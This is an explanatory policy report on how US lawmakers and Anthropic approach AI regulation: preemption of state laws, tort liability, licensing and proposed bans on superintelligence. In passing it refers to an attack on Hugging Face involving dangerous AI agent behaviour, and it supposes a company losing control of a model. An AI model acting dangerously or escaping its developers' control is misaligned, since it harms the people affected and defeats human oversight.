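In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. The ban would have overridden state laws without putting any federal safety rules in their place, and Amodei publicly opposed it. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft that would have stopped states from enforcing laws specifically about how companies develop AI models for three years. In return, the largest developers would have had federal duties. States would still have controlled how people use AI. The advocacy group Public Citizen condemned the draft, and *Free to Build*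 observes that safety rules for frontier models mostly concern development, the part that states would have given up.

Anthropic's position is less clear than Amodei's essays suggest. The draft bill it showed to lawmakers in the autumn would have overridden more state law than the FRONTIER Act, with weaker enforcement, as Mowshowitz complained in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*. He concluded that the company feared enforcement against itself more than it feared having no enforcement against anyone. Charlie Bullock, who was more favourable to the bill, suggested instead that its emergency powers were limited because a president who disliked a particular AI company could abuse the power to shut down its models.

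Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of work with the federal government, replied that the draft did not include everything the company wanted. He said that preemption should be narrow and that Anthropic would revise the text to preserve the states' role in setting standards for evaluators. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* reproduces the response. In his November essay, Amodei wrote that a federal law should be "primarily" a minimum and that states should be free to go further "in most areas". Mowshowitz agreed with Amodei. The essay is closer than the draft to what safety-focused critics want, but the words "primarily" and "most" leave room for some preemption. The text of a revised bill would be better evidence of what Anthropic will accept.

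### Liability, licensing or a ban

People who agree that companies should answer for dangerous conduct disagree about when the law should act. Sacks prefers product liability and market discipline. These mostly take effect after something has gone wrong, and they avoid the queues he expects from an approval agency. Lawsuits also allow some verification, because a court can make a company hand over its internal messages and test results.

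Liability has gaps even when the company can pay. A victim must show that they suffered a loss and that the company caused it. The Hugging Face attack caused little economic damage, so compensation for it would be small however dangerous the agents' behaviour was. American courts are also still deciding when software counts as a product. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother's lawsuit against the chatbot company Character.AI over her son's suicide go ahead, partly on product-liability grounds, but did not decide whether the company was liable.

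In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil argues that courts should award punitive damages when a smaller accident shows that a company risked a disaster too large for it to pay for. Suppose an accident costs $10 million, and the conduct behind it had a one in 1,000 chance of causing a $500 billion disaster. The expected cost of that disaster is $500 million, or 50 times the victim's loss. Adding that amount to the damages would make the company pay for the risk it took. But the Supreme Court said in 2003 that punitive damages should rarely exceed nine times the compensation, so Congress or the courts would need to change the rules for such an award to survive.

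Weil also wants companies to pay for harm from dangerous AI even if they were careful. Amodei would hold them responsible only when they fail to take reasonable care. Under Amodei's rule, a company that followed the best current practice and still lost control of a model might owe nothing. Under Weil's rule, insurers could help check developers' safeguards, since they would want to inspect them before agreeing to cover accidents.

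Licensing acts earlier, because a developer would have to satisfy a regulator before training or releasing a model, as a nuclear operator must before running a reactor. Anthropic's draft bill was weaker. It would have let the Commerce Department ask a federal court to block a dangerous model, with an independent evaluator's assessment as support. The government would have had to persuade a judge that the model was unsafe, whereas a licensing system requires the developer to show that it is safe. When the evidence is uncertain, a model would therefore be stopped under licensing but allowed under the draft bill. Amodei's November principles move closer to licensing, since they would let the government block a model through an administrative process.

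Karpf would give government agencies the leading role because he does not trust the industry to design its own supervision. A public regulator can demand access and impose penalties, but it also needs staff who understand frontier models and faces the same competition for them as METR. According to Hindustan Times, Trump said he is considering a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety but did not say who would sit on it or what powers it would have.

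Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to outlaw superintelligent AI permanently. "We must ban AI too powerful for humans to control," Casar wrote after Amodei's second essay, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). A ban avoids arguments about how fast AI development can safely go, but it would still need inspectors and penalties. Officials would have to act before a developer built a superintelligent system, so they would need to limit training at some earlier point, as MIRI's draft treaty does. A mistake in setting that limit could permit a dangerous system or prohibit a useful one.

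### Prospects in the new Congress

The Democratic majorities that take over in January improve the chances of binding rules more than the chances of a ban. The FRONTIER Act, which Trahan is revising, has Republican sponsors too. Most legislation needs 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, so a safety bill would need Republican support. Trump could also veto it, and overriding him would take two-thirds of each chamber.

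Those obstacles give companies and Republicans some bargaining power, and preemption of state laws is the obvious thing to demand in return. Mowshowitz had warned that the industry's allies might try to pass preemption before the old Congress ended. After January those allies will need Democratic votes, which should make it harder to override state laws without accepting stricter federal rules in exchange. If Congress passes nothing, SB 53 will stay in force and New York's law will take effect on 1 January, but neither law will make the companies slow down.
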